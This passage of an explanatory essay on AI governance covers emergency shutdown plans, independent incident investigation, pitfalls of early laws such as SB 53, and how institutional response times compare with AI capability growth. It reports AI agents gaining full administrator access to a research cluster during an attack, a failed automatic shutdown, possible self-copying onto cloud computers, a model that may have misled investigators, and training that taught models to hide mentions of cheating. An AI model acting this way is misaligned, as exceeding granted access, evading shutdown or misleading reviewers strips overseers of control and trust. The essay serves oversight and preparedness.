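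Companies and governments also need emergency plans for a loss of control. Each plan would specify who can order a shutdown, who takes over if that person can't be reached, and how to cancel an agent's passwords and payments. It would have to include the cloud companies whose computers a system might copy itself onto, and hospitals and banks would need a way to work without the system. Staff would have to practise, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, the first time it is known to have been needed.

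Investigations could be faster and more independent too. Platformer reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days examining the July attack at OpenAI's invitation. They found much that OpenAI had not reported. But their work did not cover what happened after agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board did not need Uber's permission to investigate the crash in Arizona.

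All of these measures would help people to prevent an accident or limit it. Resilience would also help them to recover from one.

### How early rules can go wrong

Rules made before the danger is well understood may require the wrong remedy, and laws are harder to change than company policies. SB 53 may be an example. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which seemed a reasonable way to identify the most capable models. But according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, including some of the most advanced. The law may therefore miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

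A badly chosen rule could also do harm. In 2023, a legislator might reasonably have required developers to penalise models for writing about cheating. Google's training accident suggests that this rule would have taught models to stop mentioning cheating. Large companies can also shape early rules to suit themselves, and investors quoted by Platformer suspect that this motive is behind the talk of a slowdown.

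This is a good argument against laws that prescribe a particular technique. It applies much less to laws that require companies to report accidents or admit inspectors, because the information from those reports and inspections would help lawmakers correct their mistakes. Lawmakers can also plan for revision. For example, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities change. But revision also takes time, and a company that benefits from an outdated rule may resist changing it.

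### Response times and warning times

| Response | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | A team sees their message board, late May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI announces slower training | It discovers its role, 20 July 2026 | 18 August 2026 | About 4 weeks |
| California regulates leading developers | Senator introduces the bill that the governor later vetoed, February 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | About 23 months |
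| New York does the same | Legislature passes the RAISE Act, June 2025 | January 2027 | About 18 months |
| Illinois requires audits | Governor signs SB 315, July 2026 | Requirement begins, 2028 | At least 17 months |

In the earlier example, the full danger required 32 times the capability of the first system that showed signs of it, and the warning lasted 18 to 35 months. A new state law could just about fit into 35 months, but it would take up all or nearly all of 18. The times for New York and Illinois also leave out the months spent noticing the problem and writing a bill.

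Suppose people need two months to notice a danger, 18 to pass a law and bring it into force, and 12 to complete the first annual audit, for a total of 32 months. If the warning period lasted 35 months, they would have three months to agree that the danger was real. If it lasted 18, they would finish more than a year too late. But if the law and the inspectors already existed, acting might take one month and checking three. The total would fall to six months, leaving a year to reach agreement even if the warning period lasted only 18 months.

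If the first dangerous system were already halfway to the full danger, institutions would have only 3.6 to 7 months of warning. Companies and governments with emergency powers could respond in that time, but legislators starting from nothing almost certainly couldn't.

Institutions keep pace with AI if their response times shrink at least as quickly as the time it takes AI capability to double. When capability doubled every seven months, it grew about sixfold during an 18-month response. Now that it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold in the same period. To limit growth to sixfold again, institutions would have to respond in about nine months.

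New York's law will provide some evidence from January 2027. If regulators learn of serious incidents within days, and outside researchers rarely find unreported ones, the law is probably working. It would be a bad sign if the public still learned of attacks like the one on Hugging Face only because a company chose to disclose them. It would also be encouraging if outsiders regularly tested models before companies used them widely internally, and if a company stopped training when its own threshold required it, even while rivals continued. The clearest evidence would be unannounced drills in which staff shut down a misbehaving system within minutes, followed by a long period without the same kind of accident happening again.
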